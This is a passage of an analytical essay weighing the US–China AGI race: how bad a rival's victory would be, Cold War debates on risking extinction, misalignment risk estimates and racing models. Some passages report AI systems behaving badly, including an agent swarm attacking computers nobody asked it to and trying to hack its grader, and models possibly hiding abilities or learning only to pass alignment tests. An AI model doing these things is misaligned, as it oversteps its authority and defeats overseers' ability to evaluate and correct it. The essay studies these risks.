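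Pluralism matters in this argument because nobody can be sure that today's values are the right ones. If there are moral truths, Delaney expects them to look very different from any current ideology, and he thinks a society open to argument has a better chance of finding them. Even people who don't believe in moral truths may prefer the values that emerge from a wider debate. Delaney expects power in a Chinese-led future to remain with one or a few party leaders, who would be less open to new ideas. In a civilisation spread across the universe, the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous.

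Delaney's account can therefore support very different values of v. Someone who cares mainly about the comfort of people now alive and their grandchildren could accept all of it and still regard a Chinese victory as a moderate loss. For someone who cares about trillions of future lives, the same account makes it an enormous loss, as long as an American victory would lead to the better future.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, doubted that last condition in a comment on the essay. He thought Western government might not survive the arrival of AGI, wherever it begins. Groups within Western societies could break away into self-sufficient enclaves or space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. He found this prospect very frightening. He added that the West is also home to harsh moral ideas, including the belief that some thoughts deserve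 eternal punishment, though a survey David Althaus cited in reply points the other way. Dai was "pretty torn" and wrote that he "may actually slightly prefer" a Chinese-dominated future, despite his family's history with the party. He considered both futures incredibly risky if the transition happens soon.

The disagreement is partly about variance. A society that lets groups go their own way is more likely to produce a moral breakthrough, but also a colony whose ruler does terrible things to the minds in his computers. A strong central government could prevent both. People who most want to reach the best futures should therefore lean towards Delaney, while those who most want to avoid the worst have some reason to hesitate. But a central government could also commit the same atrocities itself, and its victims would have nowhere to go.

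Dai also doubts that the mix of values in today's markets would survive AGI in any country. He expects the most efficient economy to consist of copies of one central AI, or of systems that share its values, because this avoids the waste caused by conflicting interests. If he is right, Delaney's case for the West depends on how much moral progress its open societies can make before that mix disappears.

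### Why expect an American AGI to be better?

Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government), asked readers of the forum LessWrong why someone who, like him, is a citizen of neither country should prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one. He assumed for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national interest of the great power that built it.

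The strongest answers are about the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Erich Grunewald argues that censorship would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions and early accidents in China, and cites the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. In the United States, voters, courts, newspapers and nonprofit groups could obstruct someone who tried to use an early AGI to seize power. Jackson Wagner adds that Americans will probably get a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future is settled. If automation ruined most people's economic position, he can imagine American politics moving quickly towards a universal basic income while keeping the language of capitalism, much as China adopted markets while keeping the language of socialism. These arguments depend on American institutions working long enough, and don't assume that Americans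 have better values or wiser leaders.

Some commenters expect China to share the wealth from AGI more fairly. One points to decades in which American productivity rose while workers' wages stagnated. Joseph Chu, commenting on Delaney's essay, thinks a nominally communist party is more likely to introduce "post-scarcity communism" than the owners of American AI companies, who might leave everyone else to live on an allowance. He concedes that the party might keep the benefits for itself. Wagner is sceptical because Xi Jinping, though he has campaigned against inequality, opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to stimulate the economy by helping consumers. Delaney replies to Chu that he worries the state will look after people less well once they are no longer economically useful, unless they keep some political power, which requires democracy.

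Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* disagree about how each country would treat foreigners. One points out that Americans tend to regard their values as right for everyone, which gives them more reason to impose those values on the world. A Chinese government that considered its philosophy right for China might leave other countries alone. Another commenter, JenniferRM, argues that America's universal ideals and its many citizens with roots elsewhere give outsiders a better chance of fair treatment.

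Another participant rejects the idea that Asian and Western values are fundamentally different, citing a 2011 study by Christian Welzel. Welzel used survey data from 87 countries to compare support for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and freedom of expression. The difference between Asia and the West became statistically insignificant once he controlled for development, including education and access to information. Like the example of Taiwan, this finding suggests that the comparison should be between governments rather than cultures.

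Because v depends on the gap between the two victors, any doubt about one's own government raises it. The commenter sanyer argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so the checks that make America preferable might not survive an American victory. Mako yass replies that a conspiracy inside an AI company would need implausible levels of secrecy and trust, but the conspirators might be able to use AI systems instead of human accomplices. Suppose that the best possible future is worth 1, a comfortable but stagnant one 0.05 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that a Chinese victory has a 5 per cent chance of leading to the best future and otherwise leads to the stagnant one. If an American victory has a 20 per cent chance of leading to the best future and otherwise leads to the stagnant one, v is about 0.41. Lowering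 only the American chance to 10 per cent raises v to about 0.67 and, in the earlier worked example, reduces the break-even risk from about 23 points to 12.

### How far present conduct is a guide

The Chinese state's record at home is well documented. It censors speech, runs an extensive surveillance system, has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs, and crushed Hong Kong's democracy movement after the 2019 protests. More favourably, *China won't win the AI race* notes that the government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, even though this may slow the industry down. But China still needs its workers, so the rulings are weak evidence of how the party would treat people it did not need.

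There is less evidence about how China would treat the rest of the world. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls Amodei's argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. Repression at home does not show that a government intends to rule other countries. Anthropic does cite conduct abroad, including attacks on the computers of foreign governments and companies, sales of surveillance technology, and the army's purchase of Chinese AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that China competes hard and is willing to help other autocrats, but not that it plans to govern the world.

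China currently acts under constraints that a decisive victory would remove. It has to consider foreign armies, trading partners, its own workers and the loyalty of its officials. Delaney expects a government without these worries to relax, while Amodei expects it to do things that its human enforcers would have refused to do. We cannot tell which of them is right from how a constrained government behaves, and this applies to the United States as well. *China won't win the AI race* leaves out its author's attempt to extrapolate the conduct of both countries, in which he imagined the American government using AI to automatically impose financial sanctions on people whose opinions it disliked. He omitted it because he could not tell a reasonable extrapolation from an unreasonable one. JenniferRM extrapolates from the persecution of the Uyghurs to the possibility that a Chinese AGI would kill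 everyone who is not Han, which the party's present conduct does not come close to supporting.

The party's aims may also change before AGI arrives. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years his successors were dismantling collective farms and inviting foreign investment, so a forecast of the party's aims made in 1975 would have been badly wrong by 1985. Lock-in would preserve whatever the leadership, or perhaps a single leader, believed on gaining control. With so much unknown, someone might find every v from 0.2 to 0.8 believable. In the worked example, the break-even risk falls from about 31 points to 7 as v rises across that range.

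## Could a rival's victory be worse than human extinction?

Setting v, the value of a rival victory, between 0.2 and 0.8 assumes that a future under the rival is better than extinction. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny under the rival would be worse than extinction would set v below zero. This view has consequences that people who hold it may not have noticed, and they are easiest to see when both outcomes are on one scale.

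### Measuring v with a gamble

Health economists face a similar problem when they measure how bad an illness is. In one method, the standard gamble, they ask patients what risk of death they would accept from an operation that would otherwise cure them. If the highest risk a patient would accept is 10 per cent, that patient values life with the illness at 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

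The definition of v already has this form, with a certain rival victory as the illness, victory by one's own side as the cure, and a misaligned catastrophe as death on the operating table. If r is the largest chance of catastrophe that someone would accept to replace the rival's victory with their own side's, then:

v = 1 − r

Someone who sets v at 0.5 would accept a 50% chance of winning, and someone who sets it at 0 would accept any chance of winning.

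A person with a negative v would choose certain extinction over a rival victory, so they need a different gamble. They can compare certain extinction with a gamble between the two victories. If they are indifferent when their own side's chance of winning is s, then v = −s/(1 − s). Someone who is indifferent at a 20 per cent chance has a v of −0.25, and someone who is indifferent at even odds has a v of −1.

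In the earlier worked example, holding back gives the two sides even odds if there is no catastrophe. A person with v at −1 therefore values holding back the same as extinction. They would break even if racing added 90 percentage points to the existing 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, so they should race unless racing makes catastrophe certain. At v = −0.25, the break-even increase is about 51 points. Probably few of the people who say they would rather die than live under Beijing would accept these odds on everyone's behalf.

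Such answers also reflect caution, so people who are especially wary of extinction will report a higher v than their opinion of the rival would suggest. Staking one's own life also differs from staking everyone's. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, considers the argument that people willing to die for their country should also be willing to risk nuclear destruction for it. He replies that a soldier may accept death only on the assumption that others will live.

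### Whose loss counts?

When McMahan compared nuclear war with Soviet domination, he saw that the comparison depends on whose interests count. One can consider one's own preferences, one's country, everyone now alive, or future generations as well. The choice of whose interests to count also largely determines v.

If only national independence matters, v is close to zero, because a country loses its independence whether a rival conquers it or its people die. A strategist can reach Bessent's position this way without assuming anything about how cruel China would be. But that strategist must be indifferent between a subjugated country and a dead one, and few of the country's citizens would be.

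The lives of people now alive suggest a much higher v. McMahan thought that most people in the West would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people in the Soviet bloc apparently did. He also argued that destroying everyone in the name of freedom ignores the wishes of all those who would rather live. For many people in poorer countries, he thought, Soviet domination might be no worse than their existing lives. He asked whether one would rather be a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah.

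Suppose a Chinese victory would cost Americans half the value of their lives and everyone else a tenth. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so v would be about 0.88 for someone who counts everyone alive equally. That person should accept at most a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe to prevent a certain Chinese victory. If a Chinese victory halved the value of everyone's life, v would be 0.5.

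Considering the long-term future lowers v again. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted these risks into four classes called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop much further. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of what would be worthwhile, and in a whimper it slowly loses everything of value. His examples of shrieks included a repressive world government, which he noted a small group could establish by controlling the first superintelligence.

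The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* similarly groups "unrecoverable dystopia" with extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. His dystopias include some that nobody wants but nobody can escape, some that a few people impose on everyone else, and some that the whole population wants even though they are terrible. A rival's victory would probably begin with a few people imposing their wishes, though a few generations of schooling and propaganda might make their rule popular.

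Humanity loses most of its potential under both permanent dictatorship and extinction, but these classifications don't imply that the two are equally bad. A dictatorship that preserved a tenth of the possible value would have a v of 0.1, and one that preserved a third would have a v of 0.33. *Democratising Risk* objects to grouping them together, arguing that a definition based on lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. It recommends studying how likely these disasters are separately from how bad extinction or a given kind of society would be. That is good advice for estimating probabilities, but a government choosing between racing and holding back still has to compare the outcomes. It can state the probabilities first, so that people with other values can redo the calculation.

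Some philosophers would also deny that the long-term future matters in this way, because people who never exist cannot miss anything. McMahan argues instead that if creating a person with a miserable life harms that person, then creating one with a good life must be a benefit, and we have some reason to provide it. He also borrows an argument from Derek Parfit. A Soviet victory would change who met and married whom, so different children would be born, and eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that Soviet rule had made them worse off. McMahan concludes that, as long as future generations would have lives worth living, their existence matters more than their freedom from Soviet domination. He adds that this domination "could not be expected to last forever".

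### Is there a way back?

Unlike extinction, a dictatorship might end. If k is the chance that society eventually recovers fully, and the future is worth 1 if it does and u if it never does, then the expected value of the future after a rival's victory is v = k + (1 − k)u. With u at 0.1, v is 0.55 if the chance of recovery is 50 per cent and about 0.15 if it is 5 per cent. People who agree about how bad the regime would be can therefore disagree greatly about v if they disagree about the chance of recovery.

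The record of past dictatorships supports a high k. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China also softened after Mao.

Caplan still took the danger seriously. In a passage he later quoted on Econlib (2008), he put the chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He described this estimate as a guess, and made it long before today's AI. It combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it lasts, so we cannot infer from it how durable a rival's victory would be. Caplan also warned that people who want a world government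 to manage global risks could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which is a problem for any plan to control AI through a single powerful global authority.

The most extreme regimes have ended in ways that a world regime with AGI might be able to prevent. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, point out that internal protest brought down none of them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A regime that dominated the world would face no foreign armies, and lock-in would make its founder's death matter much less.

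Permanence is nevertheless a hard condition to meet. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five. If AGI cut the annual risk to one in 100,000, the regime would probably survive for thousands of years, but it would almost certainly fall within a million. People who base a low v on the very distant future therefore need to show either that the annual risk would be close to zero or that the regime would do irreparable damage before it fell. They can reasonably reply that the next government might be just as bad, so k, the chance of recovery in the formula, may be lower than the chance that the regime falls.

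### Russell, Hook and Kavka

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about the same question in the American magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. By Russell's account in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought human extinction would be better than Russian rule over the world. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, which may be "immensely better than the past" so long as people survive. As an example, he said that only a generation separated Genghis Khan, who was horrible, from Kublai Khan, who was admirable.

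Russell admitted that Hook could have produced plenty of examples on the other side, which made a definite conclusion impossible. He then argued that any chance of a better world depends on hope, and conceded that this was not a logical argument. But his earlier remarks do contain one. Recovery is impossible after extinction but may be possible under tyranny, so even a pessimist about the regime should put some value on keeping that chance open. How much value depends on k, and Russell's example of the Mongols is less encouraging for AGI than it was for the Soviet Union. Mongol rule changed between Genghis and Kublai because power passed to a grandson with different ideas, not because anyone overthrew it. An AI that kept a founder's instructions in force would be designed to prevent that kind of change.

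Hook (1962) also considered recovery. He argued that an underground resistance could not do to a victorious Communist world government what resistance movements had done to Hitler, because those movements had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting him. He added that a Communist dictatorship sets up its own underground groups to catch its opponents, and that a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a region to hand over its rebels or be destroyed. Much of the modern argument about lock-in is the same, with a superintelligence in place of the nuclear monopoly.

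Hook called the view that the West had to choose between war and surrender "patently absurd". He expected the balance of terror to continue until both sides disarmed under controls. He thought that promising to disarm unilaterally would encourage Soviet leaders to refuse reasonable terms, and warned that the West could end up "both Red and Dead". A rival that wins the AI race could likewise lose control of a later, more powerful system. That possibility lowers v, unless one's own side would be just as likely to lose control after winning.

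By the 1980s, philosophers had made the comparison more precise. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, recalls his earlier estimate that a nuclear war between two armed powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a nuclear attack on a disarmed America. To save lives on average, deterrence would therefore have to make nuclear war at least fifteen times less likely than such an attack, and he did not believe it did. This is a break-even calculation like the one for racing, but it counts only deaths, so it leaves out any harm from living under Soviet rule.

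Gregory Kavka tried to account for that harm without using numbers. In a 1980 paper, he argued that nuclear deterrence carried a smaller risk of the worse disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a greater risk of the lesser one, domination by the rival. He assumed that people could rank the probabilities and the severity of the two disasters but had no reliable figures for either. His disaster avoidance principle says that the rational choice in that situation is the policy least likely to lead to any disaster. He concluded that deterrence was permissible.

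McMahan found a gap in this reasoning. Even if war under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, each policy also carries some risk of the other disaster. Suppose deterrence brings a 10 per cent chance of war and an 8 per cent chance of domination, while disarmament brings a 1 per cent chance of war and a 12 per cent chance of domination. Kavka's ranking holds, since 10 is less than 12, but disarmament has the lower total risk, 13 per cent against 18. Someone who can only rank the risks cannot tell which policy has the lower total.

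Another problem with applying Kavka's principle to AGI is that it treats a rival victory and a misaligned catastrophe as equally bad if both count as disasters. People therefore can't use it to avoid judging how bad each outcome is. Minimising the chance of disaster then means maximising the chance that one's own side wins and keeps control, which is also what expected value recommends when v is zero. In the worked example, the principle favours racing until racing adds 40 points of risk, however mild the rival might be.

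McMahan's alternative takes the difference into account. He prefers a policy that makes the very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly larger than the reduction. The standard gamble gives an exact exchange rate of 1/(1 − v). If v is 0.8, reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth increasing the chance of rival victory by up to five points, and if v is 0.5, by up to two.

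The AI race differs from the Cold War in three ways. Surrender would have removed most of the danger of nuclear war, so Russell could present it as a way to survive. Conceding the AI race does not remove the danger of misalignment, because the winner still has to control what it builds. Deterrence was also meant to preserve a standoff in which neither side ruled the other, while Aschenbrenner and others want to race because they expect the standoff to end. Finally, both feared outcomes may be more permanent now. McMahan noted that most scientists thought nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone, and he expected Soviet rule to end eventually. A misaligned superintelligence might leave no survivors, and a dictatorship with an obedient superintelligence might never fall.

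The way the Cold War ended doesn't settle the argument either, because one good result doesn't show whether the gamble was wise. The West kept its weapons and avoided a nuclear war, as Hook hoped, and the Soviet regime mellowed and then collapsed, which is the sort of change Russell had in mind.

### Futures worse than extinction

v is negative only if life under the victor would be, on average, worse than nothing for the people living it. Ordinary repression is probably not enough, since most people under most dictatorships want to go on living. Someone who thinks we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones could more easily conclude that v is negative. On that view, the only loss from extinction is the lives of people who exist today, while every miserable life under the rival counts in full.

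The stronger case for a negative v depends on rulers who want people to suffer. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. They judge it a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatics often think their enemies deserve to suffer, and until now the victims' deaths have ended the punishment. With advanced AI, a regime might be able to keep people, or digital minds, in agony indefinitely and with few resources. Althaus and colleagues think the very worst futures may come from AI that does what its users want, because an AI that perfectly obeyed such a ruler would make matters worse.

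To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept only 1,084, excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave impossible ages, or badly contradicted themselves about what share of humanity deserves happiness and what share deserves pain. The main item stated that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". To be counted, respondents had to agree, choose "forever" as the time that the most evil people should suffer, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Between 11 and 14 per cent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Across several similar statements, Althaus has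 given ranges of roughly 10 to 14 per cent for Americans and 16 to 19 per cent for Chinese respondents.

These figures are alarming if accurate, but readers have questioned them. One noticed that a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain. Althaus explained that this came from the unfiltered data and that the filtered figure was 10 per cent. The reader replied that such a large difference suggested that many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, and that some of their careless answers had probably remained after filtering. One of the researchers answered that random answers were very unlikely to pass the three-part test, and that the main results hardly changed without any filtering. Someone clicking at random on a seven-point scale, a list of eleven durations and a slider would pass about 4 per cent of the time, which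 supports the claim about random answers.

Answers can mislead even when respondents aren't clicking at random. On the hell item alone, 51 to 57 per cent of respondents agreed in China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, against 18 to 20 per cent in the main American and British samples, so many people in the first group agreed with the statement but didn't give matching answers elsewhere. The two groups also came from different recruitment platforms. In the United States, 39 per cent of respondents from one platform were atheist or agnostic, but only about 14 per cent from the other, so some of the gap between countries may be due to differences between platforms. Althaus and colleagues also acknowledge that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are unreliable. The survey is reasonable evidence that the wish for eternal punishment exists in every country they studied, but weak evidence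 that it is more common in China than in America.

Even an accurate survey of the public would be weak evidence about v, which depends on the wishes of the few people who would control the AGI. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). Dictators may well score higher than average on both. But a commentary under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics and malevolent rulers from "pure conquerors", who want power and have no reason to make anyone suffer for ever. Althaus and colleagues suggest that China's territorial aims may be limited to places it claims on historical grounds, which would make its government more pragmatic than the most fanatical movements of the past. China's present leaders seem closer to conquerors than to fanatics, though their successors might not be.

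A small chance of a terrible ruler can still dominate the calculation. Suppose a rival victory is worth 0.5 in ordinary cases but has a 1 per cent chance of producing a hell worth −50, which is fifty times as bad as a victory for one's own side is good. Then v, the expected value of a rival victory, is almost exactly zero. If the hell is worth only −5, v is about 0.45. Nobody has good evidence for either the 1 per cent or the −50, and an American victory could also put a cruel person in charge. People who reach a negative v this way should therefore worry at least as much about who would control their own country's AGI.

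### What would a misaligned AI leave behind?

The value of a misaligned catastrophe is also uncertain. The formula sets it at 0, which is natural if the catastrophe means extinction and nothing else. But a catastrophe can also be a permanent loss of control that some or all people survive. An AI with strange goals might leave humanity a small part of the world because it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Even if no people survived, the AI's successors might be conscious and live well, and the universe would then still contain something of value.

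A misaligned AI could also cause suffering, since it might create vast numbers of minds to do its work without caring how they felt. Althaus and colleagues warn that warring superintelligences could cause suffering beyond anything previously imaginable. They also describe an AI so eager to please a religious fanatic that, without being asked, it builds the hell he believes in. Still, most misaligned AIs would probably resemble the pure conqueror more than the fanatic, since they would have no wish to punish anyone.

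If extinction stays at 0 and victory for one's own side at 1, a misaligned catastrophe has some average value c and a rival victory some value R. The v in the break-even formula is then (R − c)/(1 − c). If R is 0.5 and c is 0.2, because survivors or AI successors would probably have decent lives, v falls from 0.5 to about 0.38 and the break-even risk in the worked example rises from 19 points to 24. If c is instead −0.5, because suffering seems more likely, v rises to about 0.67 and the break-even risk falls to 12. Someone who values a civilisation of machines as highly as life under the rival regime has a v of zero, as Bessent does, but because they think the catastrophe would be tolerable.

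## How much does racing add to the risk of misaligned AI?

The worked example so far uses a baseline risk, m, of 10 per cent and leaves open how much risk racing actually adds, d. Most evidence about AI systems bears on m, but evidence about d has to come from how companies and governments behave when they fear losing.

### The baseline risk

Opinions about m cover almost the whole range. Trump's remarks imply that it is zero. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues take him to be discounting the threat for that reason, and reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. At the other extreme, Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years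 and that humanity may not survive the transition. The percentages in the racing models described earlier, such as 25 and 75 per cent, are assumptions that the modellers chose to see what would follow.

The best-known survey is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, 40 per cent of the 2,778 AI experts surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The 40 per cent figure is also not an estimate of m, because an AI that seeks power may fail to get it.

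Since then, companies have begun to publish arguments about the risk from particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide from their makers, and that expected harm from known forms of misalignment is low. It also argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, which is a much weaker assurance than the others. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes or if dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

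Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, reviewed the argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher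 risk if there were one.

This review is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but not about AGI. If a system is safe mostly because it is too weak to do much damage, making it stronger removes the main reason to think it is safe. A low rating for current models is therefore compatible with a high value of m, which concerns systems that could take control of the world.

A better measurement may not be available soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. Anyone using the formula should therefore try values of m from a few per cent to well over half.

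### How racing could add to the danger

The most direct way to trade safety for speed is to test less. A company that finishes training a model can release it immediately or spend three months looking for hidden problems. Waiting costs the company three months of sales and gives competitors time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues add that a race diverts researchers and money from alignment and makes it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

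Racing also leaves less time between a warning and the arrival of a system that could do serious damage. The main warning in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Companies can take that long to find a hole in their own defences. Anthropic's August report disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. That gap concerned misuse by people, not misalignment, but it shows how slowly even a careful company can detect its mistakes. If capabilities become dangerous faster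 than this, companies will find some of their mistakes too late.

Competition also encourages secrecy. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible, and the redactions may even slow the race, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the conclusions and other companies from learning from the evidence.

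The last way racing can add risk is by leading companies to hand AI research to their models sooner. This speeds up the work, but staff understand less of what they are producing. Amodei believes that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building its successors, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests can no longer measure this ability well, because the models have reached the top of the scale.

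*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models several of these concerns mathematically. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to maximum speed, while safety knowledge advances separately. In the model, AI poses no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. The further that firm goes beyond this point, the higher the risk of a disaster that ruins both firms, but each further step adds no more risk than the one before.

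To see how this assumption affects d, suppose the yearly chance of disaster follows a square-root curve and is 10 per cent when AI is one step beyond the safe level and 20 per cent when it is four steps beyond. Going back from four steps to three reduces the yearly risk by less than 3 percentage points, while going back from one step to none reduces it by 10. A country already far beyond the safe level would gain little from slowing down slightly and a great deal from waiting until safety research had caught up. We do not know whether the curve has this shape. If the danger instead rises sharply near superintelligence, the last few steps before it are the most important to avoid.

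### Racing to the precipice

The standard model of how competition erodes safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how quickly it could build the AI with its talent and money if it took no precautions. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

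Score = c − s

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if s is 0.8 and 100 per cent if s is 0.

How much safety a team will sacrifice depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Armstrong and colleagues give a team's own safe victory the value 1, a disaster 0 and another team's safe victory 1 − e, where e is "enmity", so v = 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins and so has no reason to take risks, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

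The model has a separate solution for each of three assumptions about what n teams know. In each case safety cannot go above 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader wins with s = (its lead over the second team)/e.

The last of these is the easiest to understand. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.1 above that of the second team, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win by choosing a safety of just under 0.9, which it would prefer to a guaranteed safe defeat worth 0.5. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.2, where overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. The race ends with an 80 per cent chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred a safe victory by either of them.

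The table gives the average chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

More enmity and more teams both increase the danger. The danger is much smaller when μ is large, because the most skilled team then usually wins and a team gains little by cutting safety.

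Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk in their model. Teams that know nothing about their position have to choose one level of caution for every situation. Once they learn where they stand, weak teams cut safety to stay in the race, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to do the same. *AI race*, an entry in a forum encyclopaedia, points out that this finding could do harm if it encouraged secrecy, which makes it harder for teams to trust one another. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, an effect the model leaves out.

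The break-even calculation treats v and d as separate, which is a problem because v is linked to enmity. In the worked example, lowering v from 0.5 to 0 raises the added risk a person should accept from 19 points to 40. In the first two rows of the table, the same change on both sides raises the chance of disaster by between 11 and 50 points, depending on what the teams know. Persuading everyone that defeat would be intolerable may therefore add more danger than it justifies. This applies only if the rival's fear grows too, but speeches about total victory are likely to make it grow.

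The model is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Its teams choose a level of safety once, cannot stop to look at new evidence, and cannot make agreements. In the model, safety also always slows a team down, although some alignment work makes AI more useful because customers want systems that follow instructions.

### Have companies given up safety to compete?

The clearest recent case is Anthropic, which in 2026 dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Among them is that Anthropic, in the third version of the policy, abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complains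 that the company created a weaker set of rules alongside the policy, with nothing binding about how it uses its models internally.

Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. He listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for a Californian safety law when AI regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that their cost was substantial.

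Anthropic still cares about safety, and some of its choices went against its commercial interest. But it has replaced its promise to stop with a judgement it will make at the time. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when the company is most likely to judge that stopping would be a mistake. Amodei's argument about staying at the frontier makes that judgement more likely, since it gives a safety reason for not falling behind. Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, thinks competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm.

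However, there is also evidence that competition has not always kept companies from slowing down. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, to improve safety.

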